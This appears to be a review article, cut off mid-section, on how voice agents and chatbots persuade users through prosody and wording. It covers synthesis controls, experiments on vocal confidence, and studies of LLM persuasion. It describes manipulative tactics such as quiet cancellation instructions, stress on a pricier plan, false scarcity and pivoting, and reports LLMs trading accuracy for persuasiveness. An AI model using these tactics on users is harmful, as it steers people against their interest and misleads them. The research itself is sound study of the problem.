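# How conversational agents persuade with voice and wording, and what this does to users' decisions

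## What vocal and verbal persuasion are and how they are measured

Conversational agents are programs that hold a dialogue with a person in speech or text. They include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, AI systems that make and answer phone calls, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most current agents generate their replies with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. People consult these agents about purchases, privacy settings and elections, often aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation. A spoken reply can influence a listener through its words and through the voice that speaks them. Researchers try to separate the two, partly because the remedies differ, since a fact check can correct a misleading sentence but can't counter the effect of a tone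 of voice.

### One answer, two kinds of influence

Verbal persuasion is influence that comes from wording, arguments and information, whether spoken or written. In a sample exchange that OpenAI gives to developers of voice agents, a caller asks a software company's phone agent which subscription to choose. The agent compares three plans, saying for example that Basic suits someone who wants the lowest cost and Pro suits someone who needs team permissions and shared billing. The developer's written instruction asks the agent to cover key differences, tradeoffs and who each option fits. With a different instruction, the agent could leave out the price or add that most companies of the caller's size take Pro. Both are changes in verbal persuasion, and they would show up in a transcript of the call.

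The agent could also keep the original answer word for word but hurry through "Basic", pause, and then say "Pro" slowly and a little louder. The transcript stays the same, so if more callers now choose Pro, the cause is the sound. This is vocal persuasion. Much of it works through prosody, which means the pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech. The change need not be large. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) cites speech-synthesis research in which slowing a single word was enough to make it sound emphasised.

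*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) similarly separates the content of a message from its delivery. But its definition of delivery includes verbal style as well as sound, so a curt and a courteous phrasing of the same advice could differ in delivery. The transcript test, under which whatever a transcript would show is verbal, is stricter and easier to apply.

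The stress on "Pro" is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely to be chosen without removing the others or changing what they cost. If the caller has no use for team permissions and the company earns more from Pro, the same stress is a deceptive pattern (or dark pattern), a design that steers users towards choices against their interest. It may also be manipulation, but accounts differ on what manipulation requires.

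### How an agent produces speech

In the older design, speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, an LLM writes a reply, and a synthesiser converts the reply into speech. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT Voice this way, and according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), most practical spoken systems still have this structure. Each program waits for the one before it, so delays add up. *C3* (2025), a test set for spoken dialogue models, points out that transcription also discards the caller's intonation. The LLM therefore receives the same text for a doubtful "fine" and a cheerful one.

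In the newer design, a single model takes in audio and produces audio. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked like this but waited for silence before it replied. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it speaks and chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It can murmur "mhmm" while the user is talking. OpenAI opened the next version, GPT‑Live‑1.1, to developers on 19 November (自由時報電子報, Taiwan, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). GPT‑Live still passes harder questions to a text LLM in the background, and OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* advises developers to let the voice model choose the wording. The reasons for recommending Pro may therefore come from one model, and the phrasing and tone from another.

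The designs are less distinct than the product names suggest. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents a "speech to speech" product from the voice company ElevenLabs that is actually a chain. It begins its reply in about 0.6 seconds, so a chain need not be slow. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that take in audio directly with chains built on the same LLMs. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. The tested models retained information about the speaker's tone but failed to use it. An agent with that limitation cannot respond to hesitation in a caller's voice by pressing its point, even if it takes in audio directly.

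Designers of a chain can control almost every vocal feature separately, because they can mark up the text before it reaches the synthesiser. They usually do this with Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its tags set the pitch, pitch range, rate and volume of any stretch of words, insert a pause of a stated length, and request emphasis or a voice of a given age and gender. One example in the standard slows only the price in a sentence about a product's cost, to 90% of the normal rate. Commercial systems add further controls, such as the speaking styles and roles described in Microsoft's *Customize voice and sound with SSML*. A synthesiser may ignore any of these settings. According to Nuance's *Vocalizer SSML support*, that product follows rate and volume settings but ignores pitch. An experimenter who used it to compare a high voice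 with a low one would therefore play both groups the same voice, and might not notice without measuring the output.

With a single model, the designer mostly writes instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists tone, pace and conversational style among the things a developer can shape this way, and OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) includes an instruction that makes a voice go from happy to sad to angry. There are few numeric controls. The reference page *Class RealtimeAudioConfigOutput* describes a choice of voice and a speed between 0.25 and 1.5 times normal, but the speed setting only stretches or compresses audio that the model has already produced. By contrast, xAI's *Speech to Speech API* states that the prompt controls the agent's words but not the sound of its voice.

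In a chain of separate models, an experimenter can keep the text fixed and change one voice setting. A single model told to sound warmer may also choose warmer words, and OpenAI's sample instruction for faster speech explicitly tells the model not to change the content. Experimenters cannot tell a vocal effect from a verbal one unless they compare transcripts or play recordings with identical words.

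### The measurable features of a voice

Experimenters mostly change six features. The figures for pitch and syllables per second come from *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a review of 24 studies. The other values are rules of thumb from phonetics.

| Feature | What it captures | Unit | Typical adult value |
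|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | Hertz (Hz), or cycles per second | 100–120 Hz for men, 200–240 Hz for women |
| Pitch variation | How far pitch strays from its average | Semitones or Hz | Standard deviation of roughly 2–4 semitones |
| Pace | How much speech fits into a given time | Words per minute or syllables per second | 4–6 syllables a second, about 160–240 words a minute |
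| Loudness | Strength of the sound wave | Decibels (dB) | About 60 dB at one metre |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences | Seconds | Often 0.25 to 1 second within fluent speech |
| Voice quality | Roughness, hoarseness or breathiness | Several, including % and dB | On a steady vowel, jitter under about 1% |

The conversion from syllables to words assumes that English words average one and a half syllables. Within that range, Leschanowsky and colleagues cite about 180 words a minute as the best pace for recall.

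Semitones are useful because people hear differences in pitch as ratios of frequencies. A rise of 20 Hz is nearly three semitones for a man's voice at 110 Hz but only one and a half for a woman's at 220 Hz. Adding 6 dB to a recording roughly doubles the amplitude of the sound wave, but how loud it is also depends on the listener's volume setting, so an online experimenter can control only how loud one word is relative to another.

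Describing voice quality takes several measures. Jitter is the small irregularity in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the corresponding irregularity in loudness. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular tone of a voice with the noise mixed into it, and it is low for a hoarse voice.

Vocal features also tend to change together. When people speak more loudly, the tone of their voice changes too. In the W3C standard, a volume setting in decibels only scales the sound wave, while a label such as "loud" lets the synthesiser change the voice as a human speaker would. Two experiments on "a louder voice" may therefore have tested different things. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues found that studies of pitch alone, taken together, were inconclusive, and that analyses of several features at once were easier to interpret.

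### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

After the call, a researcher could ask the caller to rate how trustworthy the agent seemed, which is a rating of the agent. The researcher could measure attitude change by asking, before and after the call, how good the caller thinks Pro is, and stated intention by asking which plan the caller means to buy. Paying for Pro is a behavioural outcome, as is making a donation or granting a permission.

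None of these guarantees the next. The caller may love the voice and still think that Basic fits better. A caller who is convinced of Pro's merits may have no budget for it, and one who intends to buy may compare prices that evening and go elsewhere. A later step can also happen without the earlier ones. For example, a stressed word might tip a hurried caller into saying "Pro" without improving the caller's opinion of the agent or the plan. A correlation between ratings and purchases would not show that liking the agent leads people to buy, since people who already wanted Pro may like an agent that recommends it.

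The choice of measure matters in studies of trust in voices. In many, listeners rate their trust on a scale. In others, they play a trust game, deciding how much money to give a partner who may return some of it or keep it all. Players have something at stake, but the game still differs from a purchase. So does the task in an experiment by Vonschallen and colleagues, in which 113 people talked with a text-based agent and could then reallocate resources in scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers counted the reallocation as behaviour, and it is better evidence than a rating, but it does not show that the same people would move their savings.

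### How large an effect is, and how many people it takes to see it

To find out whether a voice caused a choice, experimenters randomly assign participants to hear different voices. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how much they wanted Pro to begin with. A control group hears either the same words in a plain voice, to isolate the effect of the voice, or no recommendation at all, to measure the combined effect of voice and words.

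For choices, researchers report the difference in percentage points. If 40% of the control group choose Pro and 46% of those who hear an expressive voice do so, the effect is 6 points. An advertisement could also correctly call this a 15% increase, since 6 is 15% of 40. Ratings have no natural unit, so researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If trust rises from 4.2 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.2, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations. In the same units, the 6-point difference in choices is about 0.12.

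Chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the voice had no effect. Power is the probability that a study will reach that threshold when the effect is real, and 80% is the usual target. For the example, the number of people needed in each group is

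n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.06² ≈ 1,065.

The 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual choices vary. The divisor is the square of the effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an effect of this size requires about 2,130 participants for one comparison. Even then, an observed difference of 6 points would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

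Few studies of voices have nearly enough participants to detect the 6-point effect reliably. In the review by Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, the median study of a voice-based agent had 86 listeners. With two groups of 43, a study would have a power of about 9%, meaning about a 9% chance of detecting the effect. Most such studies would find no significant difference, and readers might wrongly conclude that voices do not matter. To reach significance, a study of this size would have to show a difference of at least 21 points, more than three times the true effect, and journals are most likely to publish significant results. The larger of two experiments by Leschanowsky and colleagues had 594 participants. Even a sample of that size, split into two equal groups, would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

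Experimenters need fewer people if everyone hears and rates both voices, because this removes differences between individuals from the comparison. This method works for ratings but poorly for purchases, because most people make a given purchase only once. The outcomes that matter most to users therefore also require the most participants to study.

The problem is worse when the effect shrinks from one outcome to the next. Suppose an expressive voice raises trust in the agent by 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect halves at each step from trust to attitude, intention and then behaviour. Behaviour then changes by 0.05 standard deviations, or about 2.5 percentage points from a base of 40%. Detecting that change would take roughly 6,000 people per group, compared with about 100 per group for the rise in trust.

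### Four views of where the influence comes from

One view holds that the voice itself persuades, so changes in pitch, pace or voice quality can alter a listener's choice even when the words stay the same. Another credits the words and information, which should then persuade about as well in text as in speech. A third holds that speech persuades by making the agent seem human, so an obviously artificial voice, or knowing that an AI is speaking, should weaken the effect. Sceptics mainly question the size of the effect, arguing that whatever happens in an experiment, the influence shrinks in ordinary life, where people spend their own money and can hang up.

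## The view that the voice itself persuades

Listeners treat a voice as evidence about the speaker. Confident people tend to speak louder and faster, pause less and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence, and listeners judge people who talk this way to be confident. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) argues from such findings that a voice can change what people think of a proposal even when the words stay the same. A caller who hears the phone agent say "Pro" in a confident voice may conclude that Pro is the better plan, although the agent has given no extra reason to choose it.

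Researchers who study deceptive design focus instead on what listeners get to hear. *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces* (Owens, Gunawan and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined user who asks a voice assistant to cancel a premium membership. At normal volume, the assistant lists the benefits and explains that saying "nevermind" will keep them. Then it quietly explains how to cancel. In the honest version, the assistant speaks the same words at one volume, so the two transcripts would be identical. Users can reread small print on a website, but they may not realize they missed a quiet sentence. The researchers invented the scenario, so it shows how a voice could mislead people but not how many it would mislead.

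### The elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, explains why the same feature of a message can persuade people in one situation and not in another. Elaboration means careful thought about the arguments, and its likelihood depends on motivation and ability. A caller choosing software for fifty colleagues has a reason to think hard, while one taking the call in heavy traffic can't. The model places listeners on a continuum from almost no thought to close scrutiny, and a voice can affect them differently at each point.

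When people think little about a message, they use the voice as a simple cue and assume that a speaker who sounds confident is right. In one experiment that Guyer and colleagues review, researchers digitally raised or lowered the pitch of a speaker presenting a proposal. Some listeners had to hold an eight-digit number in memory and believed that nobody was likely to read their answers. These listeners found the lower voice more confident and liked the proposal more when they heard it in that voice. But the thoughts they listed about the proposal were no more favourable, which suggests that they based their opinion directly on the voice.

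When people have not decided how much attention to pay, they may take a confident voice as a sign that the message deserves some effort. Extra thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, because listeners notice their gaps. A voice can also reduce thinking if it speaks very fast, which leaves listeners too little time to evaluate what they hear. In several experiments, very fast speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more so.

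When people think hard, the voice can bias their thoughts. In the pitch experiment, a second group of listeners had no distractions and felt personally responsible for their answers. The lower voice led them to think more favourably about the proposal, and those thoughts accounted for their more favourable attitudes. According to the model, the voice can bias thoughts most when the information is ambiguous. For example, a caller might take "Pro is built for growing teams" as useful advice from a confident voice and as a sales line from a hesitant one.

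A voice can also change how much people trust their own thoughts. In another experiment, participants read a passage for or against compulsory final exams, wrote down their thoughts, and then heard the same passage read aloud. Compared with a high, slow voice, a low, fast voice made the favourable group more favourable and the unfavourable group more opposed, by making them surer of what they already thought. In a second version, participants typed their thoughts on a keyboard that sounded a low or a high tone at each keystroke, and the low tones had the same effect. Because there was no speaker, this result is hard to explain as a judgement about someone else's confidence. Both experiments were conference papers when Guyer and colleagues described them.

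Finally, the voice may be relevant evidence. Listeners had a higher opinion of a public-speaking course when the person describing it sounded confident, but confidence made no difference to their opinion of a photography course. They were arguably reasoning well, since someone who teaches public speaking ought to sound good at it.

### When a confident voice should fail

It follows that a confident voice could fail or backfire in several ways. Listeners must first hear it as confident. A low pitch doesn't convey confidence if they think the speaker has a cold, and rising intonation doesn't necessarily signal doubt in Australian English. If the reasons for buying Pro are weak, a confident delivery may make a moderately attentive caller notice. If the caller is already thinking that Pro costs too much, a confident voice could strengthen that thought. A caller who suspects that the voice is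 swaying them may correct for it, perhaps too much, and end up less persuaded than if the agent had sounded unsure.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a model that allows a confident voice to raise persuasion, lower it or leave it unchanged can fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test the model only if they set the amount of thinking in advance and predict the direction of the effect. The pitch experiment did this for low and high levels of thought. A middle level is harder to establish, because in practice it means that researchers neither distracted people nor gave them a reason to concentrate.

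Petty and Cacioppo's model also implies that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer and predict behaviour better than those based on a cue. A distracted caller who picks Pro because of the voice might regret it by the evening. But Guyer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this implication for confident and unconfident voices.

### Speakers who set out to persuade

Researchers who edit a recording choose which feature to change and by how much, and the result may not resemble anything a persuasive speaker does. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) therefore let ordinary people use their voices as they liked. Each speaker read the same text aloud twice without changing the words, once normally and once trying to persuade a future listener. Speakers who succeeded had a chance of winning a $50 gift card. Listeners recruited online then each heard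 one recording.

In the first two experiments, the text was a favourable review of a television. In the third, speakers wrote their own short reviews of a task in which people guess emotions from pictures of faces. For the fourth, the researchers recorded 44 new speakers and selected one man and one woman. Listeners chose between the faces task and a similar task with pictures of body posture.

| Experiment | Speakers heard | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Effect in standard deviations |
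|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 713 | Attitude to the television, 1–7 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | Attitude to the television, 1–7 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | Attitude to the faces task, 1–7 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,313 | Chose the faces task | 76% | 81% | about 0.12 |

The effects are small but all in the same direction, and the samples are far larger than is usual in research on voices. The first result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the second experiment reused its speakers for half of the design. The third is the most convincing of the attitude results. The fourth is the only one with a behavioural outcome, and its 5-point difference has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way. The researchers also picked two speakers whose persuasive readings differed from their normal ones mainly in volume, and they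 acknowledge that these two might have been unusually persuasive. The listeners had little at stake, since they were choosing between two similar ways to spend a few minutes.

When speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, at a higher pitch, and with more variation in volume. They also spoke faster in the first three experiments, but the 44 new speakers, who wore clip-on microphones, did not. The changes were slight. On average, those 44 spoke about 1 dB louder and nearly one semitone higher.

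Of the seven vocal features the researchers measured, only volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. However, adjusting for both reduced the effect of the persuasive readings on attitudes only from 0.10 to 0.09 on a standardised scale, so most of the effect must have another source. It may come from which words the speakers stressed, which an average over a whole recording would hide. Simply turning up an agent's volume by 1 dB is therefore unlikely to reproduce the result.

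### Why noticing the attempt did not spoil it

People often resist when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. Vocal persuasion may therefore work because listeners don't notice it. Van Zant and Berger tested this in two ways.

The researchers first made the motive obvious. In the first experiment, half of the listeners read that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, half heard the speaker say that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Both statements made people like the television less, but neither measurably reduced the advantage of the persuasive reading. In the last two experiments, the persuasive reading still worked even though listeners who heard it agreed more strongly that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them, by 0.22 and 0.29 standard deviations.

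These are differences between group averages. In the third experiment, agreement rose only from 4.18 to 4.56 on a seven-point scale, so many listeners may have noticed nothing, and those listeners could be the ones who were persuaded. Still, the results show that vocal persuasion can work even when some people can detect it.

Van Zant and Berger propose instead that speakers convey confidence through their voice without seeming insincere. People discount confident words from a biased source, but they believe that tone is hard to fake and give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. In the fourth experiment, the persuasive readings raised perceived confidence by 0.49 standard deviations and perceived sincerity by 0.43, although the researchers had expected only that sincerity would not fall. Listeners seemed to reason that someone who sounded so sure must really like the task, so it was probably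 enjoyable. The speakers also seemed more likeable and competent, but those impressions did not explain listeners' choices once the researchers accounted for confidence. Listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task.

This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the recordings but not how confident each listener found the speaker. People who found the task appealing for other reasons may have then rated the speaker as more confident. In the fourth experiment, the effect on choices was also much smaller than the effect on perceived confidence, at about an eighth of a standard deviation compared with about half.

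A comparison in the third experiment supports this view even more strongly. Van Zant and Berger asked some speakers to write their reviews persuasively and others just to describe the good points of the task. Trying to persuade helped when speakers read the reviews aloud, but not when they wrote them. However, both kinds of review praised the task, and the writers were untrained volunteers writing a few sentences. People may therefore be better at adjusting their voices than their prose, but the experiment does not show how a persuasive voice compares with a good argument.

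### Falling intonation and the strength of the argument

If a confident voice makes people think more, it should help a strong case and not a weak one. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested this prediction in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (2024), using edited recordings of human speakers. They made the pitch fall or rise on only the last word of some sentences, which was about 4% of the words in the first experiment.

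The recordings were arguments for a tax on junk food or, in the second experiment, for a scheme in which students work for their university in return for help with tuition. In the strong argument for the tax, the speaker cited an Oxford professor and promised funding for several health programmes. In the weak one, the speaker cited an unnamed student and promised partial funding for a few people. To keep attention at a middle level, the researchers left it unclear whether the policy would affect the listener. The table shows how much more favourable attitudes were with falling than with rising intonation, on a seven-point scale.

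| Listeners | Share of sentences edited | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 students in Spain | About half | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| 321 students in Canada | About half | +0.38 | −0.47 |
| 228 online workers in the UK | 75% | +0.40 | −0.36 |
| 219 online workers in the UK | 25% | +0.19 | +0.47 |

In the first three rows, the gap between strong and weak arguments was significantly wider with falling intonation. Averaged over both kinds of argument, intonation made almost no difference. In the second experiment, falling intonation increased the share of listeners' thoughts about the proposal from 67% to 76%, which supports the idea that they were thinking more. The pattern disappeared when the researchers edited only a quarter of the sentences.

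The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for either of its parts, the benefit for strong arguments and the harm to weak ones. The Canadian students were the only group in which both effects were significant. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, meaning that they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses beforehand. They also ran a further, unpublished study that found no significant pattern. When they pooled it with the other three, the benefit for strong arguments remained but the harm to weak ones did not. The safer conclusion is that when people are paying moderate attention, falling intonation helps strong arguments and has little effect on weak ones.

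Even that may overstate what a designer could gain. Every listener heard either falling or rising endings, never the unedited voice, so part of the difference may be harm done by the rising endings. Statements usually end with a fall anyway. The recordings were also prepared speeches, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that in conversation, someone who only makes assertions may seem uninterested in the other person's view.

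These results are mildly reassuring for the caller. If the caller is listening with some care, a confident voice should be more persuasive when Pro is the better choice than when it isn't. A distracted caller lacks this protection, because the voice then acts as a cue regardless of how good the reasons are.

### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

Research on trust offers broader but weaker support. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and concluded that the sound of a voice affects how trustworthy people find a speaker, but they did not identify one trustworthy voice. Eleven of the studies of human speakers looked at pitch. Four found lower voices more trustworthy, two found higher voices more trustworthy (one of them only for men), and four found no clear relationship. In the remaining study, which used male voices, listeners trusted lower voices more when the words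 were kind and higher voices more when the words were hostile.

Differences in method probably explain some of the conflict. In one study, 320 listeners heard recordings of Scottish speakers saying "hello" and rated men with higher voices as more trustworthy. Other researchers shifted the pitch of 33 voices from the same collection by 20 Hz and asked for a forced choice instead of a rating. Their listeners favored the lower pitch. The first study compared different people, whose voices differ in many ways besides pitch, while the second changed the pitch of each voice.

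The findings on pitch also don't fit the confidence account well. Lower pitch made speakers sound more confident in the experiments that Guyer and colleagues review, but Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their pitch when they tried to persuade and still sounded more confident. Speech rate seems to have more consistent effects than pitch in some settings. For instance, studies in Japan and Singapore found that faster public speakers seemed more trustworthy.

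Fifteen of the review's 24 studies took place in the UK or the US, most of the recordings were in English, and many of the listeners were students. Only three studies scored well for the diversity of their speakers and listeners. This limits the findings because preferences seem to vary between languages. British listeners trusted Scottish voices more when the voices were slightly rough or breathy, while Spanish listeners preferred them clear. The review also concerns trust in a speaker rather than persuasion. Only six studies clearly defined trust, and the review did not combine the studies' results into an average effect.

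### From human speakers to synthetic voices

Almost all of this evidence comes from human voices. Van Zant and Berger played unaltered recordings of people, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues edited theirs only slightly. About ten of the studies in the trust review were about voice-based agents, but in at least three of them the agent spoke with a recorded human voice, and two others analysed the voices of participants replying to the agent.

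The findings on human speakers give reasons to expect similar effects from synthetic speech. A synthesiser that follows its settings can lower the pitch of the last word in a sentence or vary the volume, and listeners who treat confidence as a shortcut may do so whoever is speaking. But Van Zant and Berger's explanation depends on listeners inferring that the speaker likes what they recommend and believing that a tone of voice is hard to fake. Someone who knows that an agent has never used the software it recommends, and that its developer chose its tone, has little reason to believe either. Only experiments that vary a synthetic voice while keeping its words fixed can show whether the voice itself persuades.

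## The view that the words do the work

Chatbots can change people's minds through text alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that a typed conversation about politics moved opinions by an average of about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Van Zant and Berger's three attitude experiments, reading a message aloud in a persuasive tone added about 3 to 6 points on the same scale. The comparison is loose because the first figure is the effect of a whole conversation, while the second is only the extra effect of tone of voice on a fixed text. But if text alone can move opinions this much, most of a voice agent's influence may come from its words.

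### Ten verbal strategies

A developer who wants more callers to choose Pro could instruct the phone agent to use any of these strategies.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dense factual claims | Fills the reply with statements that someone could check | "Pro has shared billing, 24-hour support, 500 GB of storage and 40 integrations." |
| Reframing | Changes what a point seems to mean | "It's not $12 a month, it's 40 cents a day." |
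| Leading question | Asks something that takes a premise for granted | "How many hours does your team lose without shared billing?" |
| Social proof | Points to what other people do | "Nine in ten new business customers pick Pro." |
| Authority | Borrows the standing of an expert | "Security consultants recommend Pro for teams." |
| Scarcity | Suggests that the chance will pass | "This price ends tonight." |
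| Emotional appeal | Evokes a feeling about the choice | "Imagine telling your team that their files are gone." |
| Hedging | Softens the claim | "Pro might be a slightly better fit, but you know best." |
| Validation | Praises the caller or the caller's view | "That's a really sharp question." |
| Pivoting | Moves to a related topic to avoid a point | Asked about the price, the agent describes the support team. |

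The psychologist Robert Cialdini described several principles of influence, including social proof, authority and scarcity. Vonschallen and colleagues include these three in their model of how AI agents persuade, but note that single features of a message usually have small effects. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) identified six strategies in transcripts of spoken conversations with an AI: evidence, reframing, leading questions, hedging, validation and pivoting.

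The ten strategies differ in how much information they give the caller. The caller can compare a list of features with what the team needs, and can do the same with the figure about other customers if it is true. The compliment contains no information about the software. People who attribute persuasion to the words can therefore mean that information persuades or that clever phrasing does. Most of the experimental evidence concerns information.

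### Facts in bulk

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 UK adults each chatted by text with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

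For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use stories, to argue from the other person's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the person's own experiences before arguing (deep canvassing). The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most successful, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both come from research on how to win over people who disagree.

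The researchers then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

Changes to the models followed a similar pattern. In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and increased the number of claims they made. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

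Because the instructions were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the facts themselves caused the effect. A reply with many figures is probably longer and may look more expert. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a long list of arguments can also act as a simple cue for someone who isn't weighing them. A caller who hears five features of Pro may conclude that Pro must be good without remembering any of them.

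Part of the effect also came from the back-and-forth of conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to rate the accuracy of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Picking the most persuasive reply also lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage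 points.

The false claims were probably a by-product, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was mild, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run short of true ones.

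The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such an agent would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. This would be a serious problem on the phone, because a caller can't easily check one claim about Pro while listening to the next.

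### AI against expert humans

If persuasion depends on information, an AI should persuade better than even skilled people, because it can recall and write facts faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. All the conversations were typed, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the three experiments on political opinions, the researchers gave the models the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts.

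Except for the random online workers, the human persuaders had a financial reason to try hard, because the best performer in each group won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues that everyone argued about.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
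| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the humans. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They read their old transcripts, marked with how far each conversation had moved the other person, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

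Limiting the AI's speed and length worked better. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it. These ratings fell nearly twice as much as ratings for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

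This is some of the best evidence that the amount of information matters. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of humans and AI models. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people who had received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. But the limit changed both the length of the replies and the wait for them, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The tie also suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, so they must have gained more from each claim than the AI did from each of its 12.

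A voice agent would lose some of the AI's advantage. At 180 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes more than a minute and a half to say, and most callers would interrupt. It could still say far more than a debater can type, so it would probably fall between the fast AI and the slow one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that speech differs from text in more than speed. Rapport may matter more in a spoken conversation, for example, which could help human persuaders.

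### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others had talked with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. A control group had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

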